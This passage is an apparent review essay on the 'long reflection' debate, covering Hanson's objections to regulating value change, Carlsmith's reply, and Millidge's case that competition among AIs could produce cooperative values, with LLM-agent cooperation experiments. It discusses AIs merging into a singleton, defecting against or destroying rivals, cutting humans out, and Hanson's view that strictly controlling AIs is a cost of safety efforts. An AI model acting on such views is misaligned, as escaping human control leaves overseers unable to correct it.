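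Ord concedes in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that "first remove every trap, then reflect" is a simplification. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. His preference for few constraints also helps, because states can repeal a treaty more easily than they can dismantle a world government. These points weaken Stocker's objection but don't remove it. Because states can repeal a treaty, it isn't a permanent choice, but it also can't guarantee safety for 10,000 years. Making the protection more reliable would bring it closer to the permanent settlement that Ord wants to avoid.

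Stocker's next objection is that people would have to give up too much. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and he asks why they would all sacrifice their own interests for descendants more remote from them than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. Some groups would also be tempted to break the agreement. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain an enormous prize, each would want to leave first, and would think it foolish to wait if it feared that another was about to go. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop them.

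Ord thinks critics exaggerate the sacrifice. He says Hanson and others are criticizing a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is complete. The limits would apply to radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. The 500 generations could still have new medicines and better trains, so their lives would be much easier than under a total ban. Narrowing the limits helps less with preventing a race, because the radical steps offer the biggest rewards for going first.

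Stocker thinks the best reply is that the reflection might be very short. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived have together performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, while a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. Such a machine could match all past human thought in a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy is mostly computation, the work might take a few days. But somebody would have to build the machine first, and Stocker points out that humanity could make irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

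In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill gives a different reason to resist this shortcut. He says it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people keep the final judgement or hand it over very gradually.

Finally, Stocker doubts that people can do philosophy detached from their circumstances. Thucydides wanted his history to be a possession for all time, but he could not have written it without living through a particular war. If Aristotle's surroundings explain his mistakes, they may also explain his insights. The philosophers of the long reflection would be influenced by their surroundings too, and they might defend whatever their society depended on, as Aristotle did. Stocker also suspects that there is no single answer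 for them to find. He takes up the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that good things can exclude one another, as the freedom of Athens excluded the discipline of Sparta.

This objection is strongest against a world that lets academics decide its future. It is weaker against Ord's version, in which politics and religion continue as usual. MacAskill also accepts that people might never agree, and suggests that part of civilisation could then be devoted to art and flourishing and another part to pure bliss. Stocker's point is a reason to expect less from reflection, but it gives little reason to decide sooner, since people deciding today have blind spots just as future philosophers would.

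### Flawed thinkers and AI advisers

Dai, a computer engineer, argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that the phrase "long reflection" is too flattering because it suggests that people lack only time to think. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, they treat morality as a contest for status, and a plausible argument or flattery can easily lead them astray. He doesn't expect aligned AI to solve this by helping people think. He is hopeful because humans have somehow improved over a very long time despite these failings, so he wants to preserve the conditions in which that happened and give nobody the power to derail that progress permanently.

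Ord replied that he endorses both ideas and regards them as parts of the same thing. He and Dai still disagree about the order. Dai believes humanity can't become secure until the correction is largely finished, because people this flawed might wreck the process early on or end it too soon out of overconfidence. Ord would address the urgent dangers first and then deliberate.

Dai calls humanity's past improvement mysterious, but a commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* offers a mundane explanation, which is that machines and wealth have made it easier to be decent. A noble in 1526 had many uses for slaves, while a rich person in 2026 can pay for help, and public figures behave better because cameras are watching. If this explanation is right, much of our moral progress was a by-product of technology. More centuries of discussion might then add little, and a period of reflection that slowed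 technology too much could stop the improvement.

MacAskill's recent proposals focus more on what to do about AI in the near future. *Better Futures* lists four ways to keep our options open: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the period of very rapid progress that AI may cause. Temporary commitments would soften the lock-in paradox. For instance, a treaty against settling other star systems could expire after thirty years unless its members renewed it. However, they might let it lapse at the worst moment or keep renewing it automatically for ever.

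He has also adopted a broader goal, "viatopia", which a commenter on Dai's post describes as a world almost certain to think carefully and then act on its conclusions. Dai notes that MacAskill explicitly places viatopia after superintelligence, whereas Dai and Ord would like the thinking to happen first.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI systems, whose character a few people at a few companies currently determine. If someone asks an AI whether to put an ageing parent in a care home, a perfectly obedient system might just work out what the person wants to hear. MacAskill would prefer one that helps them reflect on their own values, without telling them that a particular ethical theory, such as Kant's, is right. He also suggests that giving AI systems a broad goal might be safer than giving them none.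 One such goal is a world where power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge and people can reflect.

This approach would protect deliberation through the advisers that people already use, and it might need less from a world authority. But it relies on the companies to choose that kind of adviser. MacAskill also does not claim to know where the deliberation should lead. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

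## The case that regulating value change is the greater danger

Ord and MacAskill treat waiting as the cautious choice, because people who wait can still change their minds. Hanson thinks that a power able to make everyone wait could end up fixing values for good. He attacked the long reflection in a 2021 essay and added to the argument in 2022, in his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book. Set out as premises, his case goes like this:

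1. People's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost.
2. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a few catastrophes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic.
3. A system with that much control would deserve the name "world government".
4. People living under it would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal.
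5. If ending the system required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.
6. A body strong enough to protect deliberation, or to limit competition between nations, could also impose lasting values of its own.
7. Many people who favour such limits want today's values to win and fear that they would lose a fair contest.

If he is right, an attempt to keep values open to change could stop them from changing. But he argues for some of these premises and only guesses at others.

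### Which premises Hanson argues for

Hanson supports the claim about small choices by pointing out that people's actions, expectations and desires are correlated. Suppose the families in a city each buy a car for their own reasons. Shops move to the ring road, employers start to assume their staff can drive, and forty years later the city can't stop relying on cars without being rebuilt. A series of reversible choices has produced a nearly irreversible result. Hanson gives no measurements, but the pattern is familiar enough that he hardly needs them.

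The same thing could happen with steps that Ord wants people to think about before taking, such as genetic improvements to human biology. One reader of Hanson's essay thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease and ageing cells while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that let people live past 120. Each new treatment would look like ordinary medicine, and there would be no obvious place to stop.

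Another reader objected that Hanson relies on changes that people could still reverse in principle. A long reflection could allow many of those and forbid only irreversible steps. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if we ignore cost, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. This is a fair point about most social changes, but no amount of money would bring back ships that had already left for other galaxies. Ord's long reflection could therefore forbid such launches and still allow cars.

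The claim that only a world government could prevent all harmful changes depends on a comparison with preventing nuclear war. Inspectors trying to do that can watch a limited number of reactors, enrichment plants and missile bases. To prevent every lasting change in how people live, they would also have to watch schools, shops, churches and homes. Hanson is surely right that this would take much more power, but his point matters only if somebody wants to prevent every lasting change.

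Hanson predicts that people would come to prize a static world, but he offers no evidence for this. One critic replied that most of human history was very static compared with the last two centuries, so people already seem well adapted to stasis. The critic meant this as an objection, but it partly supports Hanson, because people who take easily to a static society are less likely to end it.

Whether a small group could keep the system going depends on the rule for ending it. Hanson's claim is conditional, and he calls a permanent regime "a very real possibility" without giving it a probability. Under MacAskill's idea of temporary commitments, the restrictions would expire unless renewed. If renewal took nearly everyone's vote, a small group could end the reflection too early but could not prolong it. The designers would have to decide whether ending it too early was worse than letting it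 go on too long.

Hanson says only that protective bodies "seem to risk" imposing their own values. He infers this from what such bodies could do, and doesn't estimate how often they would do it. Many countries have armies that could seize power but never have. But a world body that imposed its values would not have to deal with foreign governments or people who flee abroad, as an army that seizes power in one country does.

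Hanson also fears the power of "global mobs." He thinks a worldwide community of elites has formed over the last half century, and that its shared norms already put strong pressure on people everywhere. So protecting the reflection through public opinion instead of through a government would not reassure him much.

Hanson's remark about motives is a guess: he prefaces it with "I think" and exempts MacAskill from it. It is relevant to how a regulator would behave, because people who joined one to protect today's values would probably use it for that. But it can't show that regulation is a bad idea, since people can support a good policy for a bad reason. Hanson also says it is "my guess" that regulation would make values converge faster than competition would.

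### Why rulers would hold back growth and expansion

In 2014, Hanson described controlling value change as a new goal for regulation. He expected more people to want it because people are living longer and society is changing faster. If people lived for 300 years and had children at 30, ten generations would be alive at once, and the oldest would have grown up in a very different world from the youngest. Advertising, schooling or direct changes to the brain might also make values easier to alter, though he was less sure of this. Older people would disapprove of the young more than they do now and would have a smaller share of influence.

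Some of them would ask their rulers to intervene. An obvious response would be to slow growth and restrict the creation of descendants whose values change easily. Hanson thinks people fear AI largely because of rapid growth and changeable values, so AI systems would be an early target.

Rulers would also have their own reason to restrict expansion, because distant places are harder to control. An order from Earth would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and by then the settlers might no longer care about obeying it. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could delay large-scale settlement until it had the technology to keep itself stable. If Hanson is right about rulers, they might never feel ready to allow it.

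His deeper worry is decay, because he thinks competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust protection against systems that rot or destroy themselves. A retailer that becomes slow and complacent loses customers to its rivals, and an empire that does so loses provinces to its neighbours, but a world government would have no neighbours. He compares the enthusiasm for central control with the mood around 1900, when many people heard that the efficient scale of organisation was rising fast and that nations which did not follow would fall behind. Some nations then built vast, intrusive states, which most people now think went much too far.

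Hanson also thinks the record of competition is better than its critics allow. Animals with brains have existed for at least half a billion years and about a hundred billion humans have lived, and he believes that on average those lives were worth living. Bostrom's warning that past trends need not continue applies here, but Hanson's argument doesn't require a guarantee that they will. He accepts that gambling on a single ruler might make sense if we were quite sure that every other path led to almost nothing of value, but he sees no good reason to be that sure.

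He adds that people who want to preserve human values rarely say how specific those values are. Nobody expects our descendants to keep our taste in clothes. If they came to communicate mostly by text, lost interest in sound, and left music to a small minority while enjoying other arts, Hanson wouldn't find this terrible, let alone terrible enough to risk everything to prevent it.

### Cultural drift

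These arguments present competition as tolerable, but Hanson has since argued that we may need it. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reports that he said he was "scared" by a problem he calls cultural drift, in a talk at the 2024 Manifest conference.

Hanson's cultural drift is narrower than value drift. Competition can cause values to drift, but cultural drift happens when competition is too weak to correct a culture's norms. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car on a winding road, which stays on the road only if it is slow enough and the driver reacts quickly enough. Similarly, a culture stays on course only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them, compared with how fast their surroundings and norms are changing.

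Hanson says these conditions looked good three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them reluctant to change, and they often faced war, famine and disease. Neighbours soon replaced any culture that adopted a harmful norm. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then largely into a single culture that elites share around the world. The world economy now doubles in under twenty years, and cultures hardly ever die. People also admire activists who change moral norms, though few of those changes have much to do with helping a culture survive.

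Under this theory, technology and business practice can still improve quickly even if other things get worse. A company can try a new way of managing its warehouses on its own, and if the idea is bad, it will lose money and its rivals will avoid the same mistake. But one couple can't easily change the age at which people expect to marry or which careers earn respect. Norms like these vary mainly between whole cultures, so selection can improve them only if there are many cultures. If there are 100,000 and one in a hundred adopts a disastrous norm, 99,000 are left to take over, but if there is only one culture and it adopts such a norm, there is no other culture to replace it.

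Falling fertility is the main example. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that births worldwide peaked in 2016, and he expects the population to start shrinking in about thirty years and innovation to stop afterwards. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 people would number almost ten billion after three centuries. Hanson suggests that such groups might then build a rich, peaceful world culture, which would also start to drift.

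Hanson is less confident about his other examples, such as rising mental illness, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on schools and medicine. Even fertility doesn't clearly support the theory. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as South Korea, Italy and Iran, which may be because their cultures have merged or because contraception and wealth lower fertility almost anywhere. Bostrom explains small families without any merging of cultures. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that literacy and vaccination have spread around the world along with much else from rich countries. So merging can spread good practices too, though it would remove the comparison between cultures that might later expose a bad one.

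If the theory is right, it gives Hanson a stronger objection to MacAskill's proposals. Hanson thinks differences in fertility are the main selection pressure still acting on cultures, and MacAskill's limit on national populations would weaken that pressure. MacAskill's charter cities would add variety, and Hanson supports more experiments of this kind. But variety alone would not correct bad norms, because if outsiders rescued every failing city, its norms would survive too.

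Hanson admits that we may not like an adaptive culture, since "adaptive" here means only that the culture lasts and spreads. He replies that maladaptive cultures disappear, so people who care about democracy, gender equality or open inquiry will have to combine those values with whatever makes a culture last. This is good advice for a reformer, but it doesn't show that those values can be combined with what makes a culture last, and most of the groups he expects to win are not known for gender equality.

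### Hanson's own remedies

The most direct remedy would be to bring back the old conditions by breaking the world into insular groups, or by reviving poverty, war and disease. In *the end of culture*, Hanson sets these options aside as terrible or infeasible. He now favours steering culture deliberately. People would have to learn to manage a culture, perhaps by practising on companies first, and they would need more competent governments. They would also have to care more about whether their culture lasts, and he thinks changing people's values would be the hardest part.

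*Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* describes three ways to do this and calls each a long shot. In one, a large country would adopt futarchy, Hanson's proposal for a government in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. The country would tie its government to a goal that citizens held sacred and that a declining civilisation would reach late or never, such as having a million people living in space. In another, smaller groups would create markets that estimate how well each group will be doing in a few centuries, then reward or fire their leaders as the estimates rise or fall.

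The remaining option is to let profit-seeking firms manage more of life. For instance, parents could be given a share of the taxes their children will pay as adults, which they could then sell. An investor who bought the share would have a reason to pay for the child to attend a good school. Hanson expects most people would hate this.

In *Cultural Scope*, he makes the more modest suggestion of reducing the number of things that large-scale culture controls. If medicine and law relied less on prestige, for example, more of their practices could vary locally, and a harmful shift in elite norms would affect less of life. He concedes that nobody understands well what determines this scope.

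AI might also help with cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that digital minds would face much stronger selection than we do, because cheap copying would push their wages down to subsistence. They might still merge into a single culture, and he sees no reason their norms would naturally drift less than ours. If humans controlled them strictly, they could not form their own cultures, and the drift would continue. He calls this "yet another neglected cost of AI safety efforts".

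*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* advises people not to love AIs so much that they protect them from market competition, or fear them so much that they bind them to human culture. A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things, including a culture's ability to spread, its members' ability to have children, and an AI system's ability to make money for its owner. These can conflict, and the reader thinks modern capitalism is a cause of low birth rates. The objection is strong, because a world full of profitable AI systems could have thriving cultures and very few people.

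Hanson's remedies are also hard to reconcile with his distrust of regulators. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, he says deliberate evolution, which is close to what Bostrom wants, might be better than reviving blind evolution. He complains that earlier proponents, including the psychologist B.F. Skinner and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, offered no concrete way to stop leaders from pretending to manage culture while serving themselves. His own answer is to pay leaders according to market estimates. But those estimates concern results centuries away, so traders would need to trust that somebody will still be there to measure the results honestly and pay out. His futarchy would also need a country large enough to affect the fate of the whole civilisation, and such a country could be dangerous if its leaders learned to manipulate the markets.

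His fear of a society that prizes stasis also seems to conflict with his advice in *Five Slogans* to change "hows, not whys", meaning methods but not basic values. He can resolve this. The peasant cultures he admires each resisted change, but there were many of them, and the ones that got things wrong disappeared. If a single static world culture got things wrong, there would be no other culture to replace it.

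### Does Hanson care less about present values?

Some critics think Hanson opposes control over values mainly because he doesn't mind losing them. The complaint goes back to *Book Review* (2016), Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on emulations. Hanson expects emulations to work very long hours and mostly not to mind, because they are copies of people who love working. He also expects them to have almost no hunger or petty crime. He advised readers who found this disturbing to look at it first from the emulations' point of view.

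Alexander credited Hanson with imagining future values that would upset even people who call themselves relaxed about change, but was less sure that Hanson deserved credit for not being upset himself. He complained that many people approve in advance of whatever their descendants will believe only because they imagine those descendants as slightly more progressive versions of themselves. He conceded that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. Still, he wanted to be able to say that his values, though perhaps provincial and arbitrary, were his own and worth defending.

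A later critic used Alexander's review to explain why Hanson opposes the long reflection. The critic argued that Hanson has no strong wish to make the future good by current values, so he sees little point in a project designed to do that. Hanson denied this, saying that he does have values and that the world of *The Age of Em* contains "probably more of what I value than does our world today".

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he had already pointed out that most people admire workaholics, and he couldn't see why they would find nothing to value in emulations absorbed in their work. He also doubted that employers would want to remove most of human nature. Breaks make workers more productive, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and people who get on with their colleagues often do better than people who only complete their tasks. He observed that Alexander wrote long essays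 while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and concluded that employers would want many copies of Alexander much as he was.

But Alexander worried mainly about what would happen later. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software, until it makes batteries only for trucks that supply other automated companies. The economy keeps growing after nobody is left who wants anything from it. He thought emulations would be hardly different if they were on permanent stimulants and their bosses controlled their sense of reward. Hanson's reply is convincing about the early years, when nobody would know how to redesign a mind, but much weaker about the distant future, for which he said he could offer no assurances. As one of his readers noted, a company would have good reason to switch to an altered emulation that did the same work with 10%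 less computing power. Many such changes could remove much of the original mind.

### Carlsmith's reply

*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, responds to a related argument of Hanson's. Hanson thinks people who fear AI are showing prejudice against outsiders. He argues that future humans would also end up with values very different from ours, mostly for reasons that have little to do with reflection, yet few people want to control them. He suggests we should therefore be more relaxed about AIs too.

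Carlsmith doubts the comparison, because he isn't convinced that training AI systems for human jobs would give them anything like human values. But if human values would drift so far that we would find the resulting world worthless, even after understanding it fully and thinking about it carefully, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more control over it. We could have that control without fixing today's opinions in place, by leaving room for changes we would endorse on reflection.

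Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not stop us from differing from them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone would be glad of the process that gave them their values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. Perhaps we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would then be relieved that he had not made it permanent. But if the Greeks would still be horrified by us after careful thought, their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would horrify us in the same way.

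Carlsmith's argument is a serious problem for anyone who says that our descendants' values will be awful by our standards and that we shouldn't mind. Hanson came close to saying this when he predicted descendants who simply value having more descendants. At other times he says only that he expects modest drift, which he finds good enough. Carlsmith's argument assumes that the future would be worthless to us, so it has much less force against this milder view.

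It also doesn't weaken the premises about world government, which don't depend on how much anyone likes value drift. Someone who loathes the world of *The Age of Em* can still believe that a body with the power to prevent it would impose something worse. Carlsmith shows that we may have good reason to want control, but not that those who got it would use it as we hoped.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort, and his follow-up essay explains where it comes from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, argues that value is fragile, so a powerful mind with slightly wrong goals could create a worthless world. Carlsmith applies this argument to people. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky would consider a disaster. If small differences matter that much, we each have reason to fear almost everyone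 else's values, and even our own after they have changed a little. In the extreme case, each person could trust the future only to themselves as they are at this moment.

Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a badly designed AI. But his example supports Hanson's suspicion of the demand for control, because the more precisely the future has to match our values, the fewer people we can allow to influence it.

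### A total halt and lesser limits

Hanson's premises are most persuasive against a plan to prevent practically all irreversible change for centuries and allow little except discussion. Almost nobody defends that plan, which is why Ord calls it a straw man. Hanson says that preventing small choices would take very intrusive control, but a treaty limited to the radical steps that worry Ord would leave those choices alone. Under such a treaty, people would still live in a changing world, so they would be less likely to learn to love a static one.

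Hanson accepts that we might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. One reader of the debate suggested banning the most powerful AI for decades, until the world's governments agreed on what to do. Such a ban seems closer to Hanson's exception than to the regime he attacks, though it could become permanent if the governments never agreed.

Lesser limits would also achieve less. While the treaty held, norms would keep changing for ordinary reasons, including fashion, new technology and perhaps the cultural drift that Hanson describes. After a few centuries, the people who eventually decided about superintelligence might have values that no one had argued for. Ord can accept this because he trusts the messy process that has changed moral views so far. Anyone who doesn't trust it would want stricter limits, and Hanson's warning about intrusive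 control applies much more strongly to those.

Another critic accepted Hanson's warning but said the risk was worth taking. The critic agreed that a permanent long reflection would be stifling, but preferred it to extinction and to the values that unrestrained competition among emulations might produce. Hanson said he would choose an unrestrained world of emulations over an eternal reflection. When asked about a reflection lasting only a century, followed by some constraints on emulations, he said he had no great confidence that the constraints would improve anything.

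## The case that competition produces cooperative values

Hanson defends competition mostly by arguing that regulation would be worse. The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about what competition itself would produce. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), the text of a December 2025 workshop keynote, he argues that kindness, reciprocity, curiosity and anger at cheats all arose under harsh competition, so it need not destroy them.

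Millidge considers a future he calls "AI polytheism", where perhaps trillions of AIs compete and none of them rules the rest. If they competed as fiercely as Alexander feared in his essay on Moloch, they might all become identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Millidge replies that some living things already compete this fiercely without becoming identical.

### Why plankton stay diverse

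Many kinds of plankton coexist in the sea, even though they compete for sunlight in water that is much the same over huge distances. Fierce competition therefore does not always produce a single winner.

Millidge gives several reasons. One is diminishing returns, because a cell that already catches most of the light reaching it gains little by catching more. Another is that every organism has limited energy. Energy spent on a thick shell can't go into growing quickly, so a tough, slow-growing species and a fragile, fast-growing one can both survive. New species also create niches for others, such as parasites that live on them or scavengers that eat their waste.

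Millidge relies most on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes common. When one species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Suppose the number of copies each member of a new type leaves per generation falls steadily from 1.5 when the type is rare to 0.5 when it makes up the whole population. If members of every other type leave one copy each, the new type will spread until it makes up half the population and then stop. Millidge compares this to politics, where everyone else unites against whoever is about to take over.

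This is a good answer to the fear that all competitors will become the same, but Bostrom feared a world with nobody whose life matters. His mindless outsourcers could produce such a world even if it had thousands of different specialised modules. Frequency-dependent selection also protects rare types whether or not they are nice. A cheat may do very well among trusting neighbours and badly among other cheats, so some cheats would probably survive.

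### How competition could favour kindness

Millidge therefore needs a separate argument about values. He observes that people care about one another even though our ancestors lived under severe competition, and he thinks this is because cooperation is a powerful way to compete. When everyone else fights alone, a few people who form a group can beat any of them. But cheats can ruin a group, so successful groups also need ways to deter them. Anger does this by making people willing to punish cheats, and envy helps to stop any member from becoming too powerful. Curiosity and play have a simpler use, since animals that explore learn more about their surroundings.

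Other mammals have similar drives, and Millidge takes this as a sign that the drives are not unique to humans. Cultures then turn the drives into abstract values such as justice and duty, which they can teach to children. Millidge describes liberalism as a technique that lets people with different beliefs work together, and says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He thinks AI societies might invent something similar for the same reasons.

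Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, or spare resources. Alexander counted it among the things that protect what we value, but Millidge thinks creatures with slack mostly drift at random into strange habits that help nobody, much as Hanson says cultures do when selection is weak.

The argument is weakest where it moves from our history to a general rule. One reader of the talk replied that evolution could have given a social, tool-using animal instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. We know of only one species that has built a civilisation, so we can't tell how often competition leads to anything like human kindness. A commenter who appears to be Millidge accepts much of this in the discussion, replying that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but doesn't always.

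### Would AI agents meet the conditions?

Millidge lists six conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve. One is that agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can stop a bully. Alliances could still work against an AI system that was stronger than any single rival, as long as it wasn't stronger than all of them together. Nobody knows whether the leading AI would stay within that limit. Humans would probably be much weaker than the AIs, so the condition could hold among AIs but not between AIs and humans.

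Cooperation also requires gains from trade. People want many different things and can usually find something to exchange, but AIs might have narrower goals. Millidge imagines one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers. They would have less to offer each other than two people would, though both might still prefer dividing the available metal to fighting over it.

Reputation depends on memory, which AIs should be good at. People often get away with bad behaviour because others forget it, whereas an AI could keep a record for centuries. But reputation also depends on a stable identity, and an AI with a bad record might be able to start again as a fresh copy under a new name.

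Communication should be even easier, because AIs might pass their internal states directly to one another instead of putting them into words. Humans would be slow partners by comparison, though Millidge hopes brain implants will let us keep up.

AIs might also have better defences against cheating, since they could inspect one another's code or read one another's thoughts. But if these defences were perfect, the AIs would have no use for anger at cheats, or perhaps for trust. Millidge accepts that many human values would then disappear, and wonders whether that might be good.

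The last condition is that agents can't calculate everything. Millidge sees rules like "thou shalt not steal" as summaries of what usually benefits the agent, which people follow because they can't work out every case. An AI with enough computing power might calculate each time whether to betray its partner. Even if it always decided not to, it would have no values in the ordinary sense.

AIs seem least likely to meet this condition. *SODE* (2026) provides slight evidence from games between language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In groups without steadfast cooperators, models built to reason at length used more words related to defection when explaining their moves, while ordinary instruction-following models used more cooperative words. But word counts are only indirect evidence of how an agent decides.

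### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Memory lets agents reward and punish one another over time. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. According to *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Robert Axelrod's classic computer tournament used these payoffs. In a single round, defecting always scores higher, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

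Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *p* of another, and that your rival cooperates until you defect but then never forgives you. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *p*), so if you always cooperate you can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points. If you defect from the start, you get 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when

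3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/2.

If the chance of another round is 50%, both plans earn 6 points. At 90%, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14. At 25%, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

Millidge recommends a more forgiving strategy, a version of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Forgiveness stops one mistake from ruining a relationship, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating. Against plain tit-for-tat, you could defect once for 5 points, accept 0 in the next round, and then return to mutual cooperation. Cooperating in both rounds would be worth 3 + 3*p*, so you have a reason to cheat if *p* is below two thirds.

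Long-lived AIs might expect to meet again many times, which supports Millidge's argument. But repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If everyone else always defects, a lone cooperator gains nothing. The argument also assumes that no player can end the game, but an AI able to destroy its rival could defect once and never face punishment. Cooperation therefore still requires roughly equal power, even in a very long future.

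### Cooperation without humans or affection

Several people who replied to the talk accepted that AIs might cooperate but doubted that this would do humans any good. One compared AI coalitions to corporations. It is useful that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but this commenter didn't care about them for their own sake and thought a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed out that human cooperation has mostly been among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

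The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports an argument by Liam Patell, a researcher at GovAI, that competition between states can preserve their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two compete. This would help humans only if states still gained something by looking after them.

Another objection, from a reader, is that acting like a friend because it is useful isn't the same as valuing friendship for its own sake. The limit on calculation that Millidge describes doesn't remove this difference. People follow thousands of useful habits without thinking and drop them as soon as they stop being useful, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar. Neither an AI that cooperated out of habit nor one that calculated every time would be a friend, though the first might take slightly longer to betray its partner.

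Millidge's argument is more convincing about honest dealing than about affection. If AIs could read one another's minds, each would look for a partner it could verify would stay loyal even when betrayal was profitable. Caring might then be an advantage, but a program that could not break its promises would be just as good a partner, and it wouldn't need to feel anything.

AIs' ability to copy themselves further weakens the argument that competition produces cooperative values. Humans need loyalty and kindness partly because they work with people whose interests differ from theirs. An AI that wants more workers can copy itself, and copies that all want the same result have less to bargain over.

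Merging could remove the competitors altogether. Millidge argues that the pharaohs never conquered the whole world, even though each conquest paid for more troops, because they had to rely on generals who might want the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send out copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. Minds might then combine into "super-minds". He compares this to the point in evolution when single cells joined to form animals. Once joining was more advantageous than staying independent, all minds might end up in a single super-mind.

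Millidge concedes that this would be a singleton and that there might be no way out of it. He hopes its values would be a mixture of its members' values, because a mind would refuse to join if the others offered it nothing it cared about. In a reader's example, a mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power joins one that wants paperclips, and the merged mind cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. The weaker mind might be better off than before, but the result would hardly be a balanced society. If the alternative was destruction, the weaker mind might accept almost nothing.

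A single mind could be hard to hold together. Thoughts can't travel faster than light, so a mind spread over several star systems would take years to finish a thought, and its distant parts might develop different values. Some parts might also start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. Millidge doesn't claim to know how this would turn out. If everything did merge, competition would have produced the kind of central power Hanson wants to avoid, without anyone setting out to regulate values.

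### Experiments with language-model agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment on cooperation in a population of language models. Each of 12 agents started with ten units of a resource. In every round, agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and a little about the recipient's earlier partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

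Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. In the successful runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. A society may have to start out fairly generous for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to be sure. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, the Claude agents became richer and the Gemini agents poorer, because Gemini punished in 14% of encounters. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies whether or not selection favoured them.

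Some experiments support Millidge more directly. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language models played members of a prehistoric hunter-gatherer band. Across 20 runs in four settings, mutual help was the main reason agents survived, and selfish agents did badly. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three small models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and reported that two needed both repeated meetings and competition between groups to keep cooperating.

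*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups did much worse than smaller ones. It simulated 512 users, each of whom had one of three models write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. The agents played three games in which individuals gain by taking more than their share, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. After 2,000 generations, groups of four achieved 57% to 91% of the possible range of total payoffs, depending on the game. Groups of 64 achieved only 4% to 23%, and selfish strategies dominated.

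These agents could not communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so they could not build reputations or punish a particular cheat. Millidge's conditions would predict their failure, but it also means that competition didn't supply the missing conditions by itself. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of AI agents will need institutions that support cooperation.

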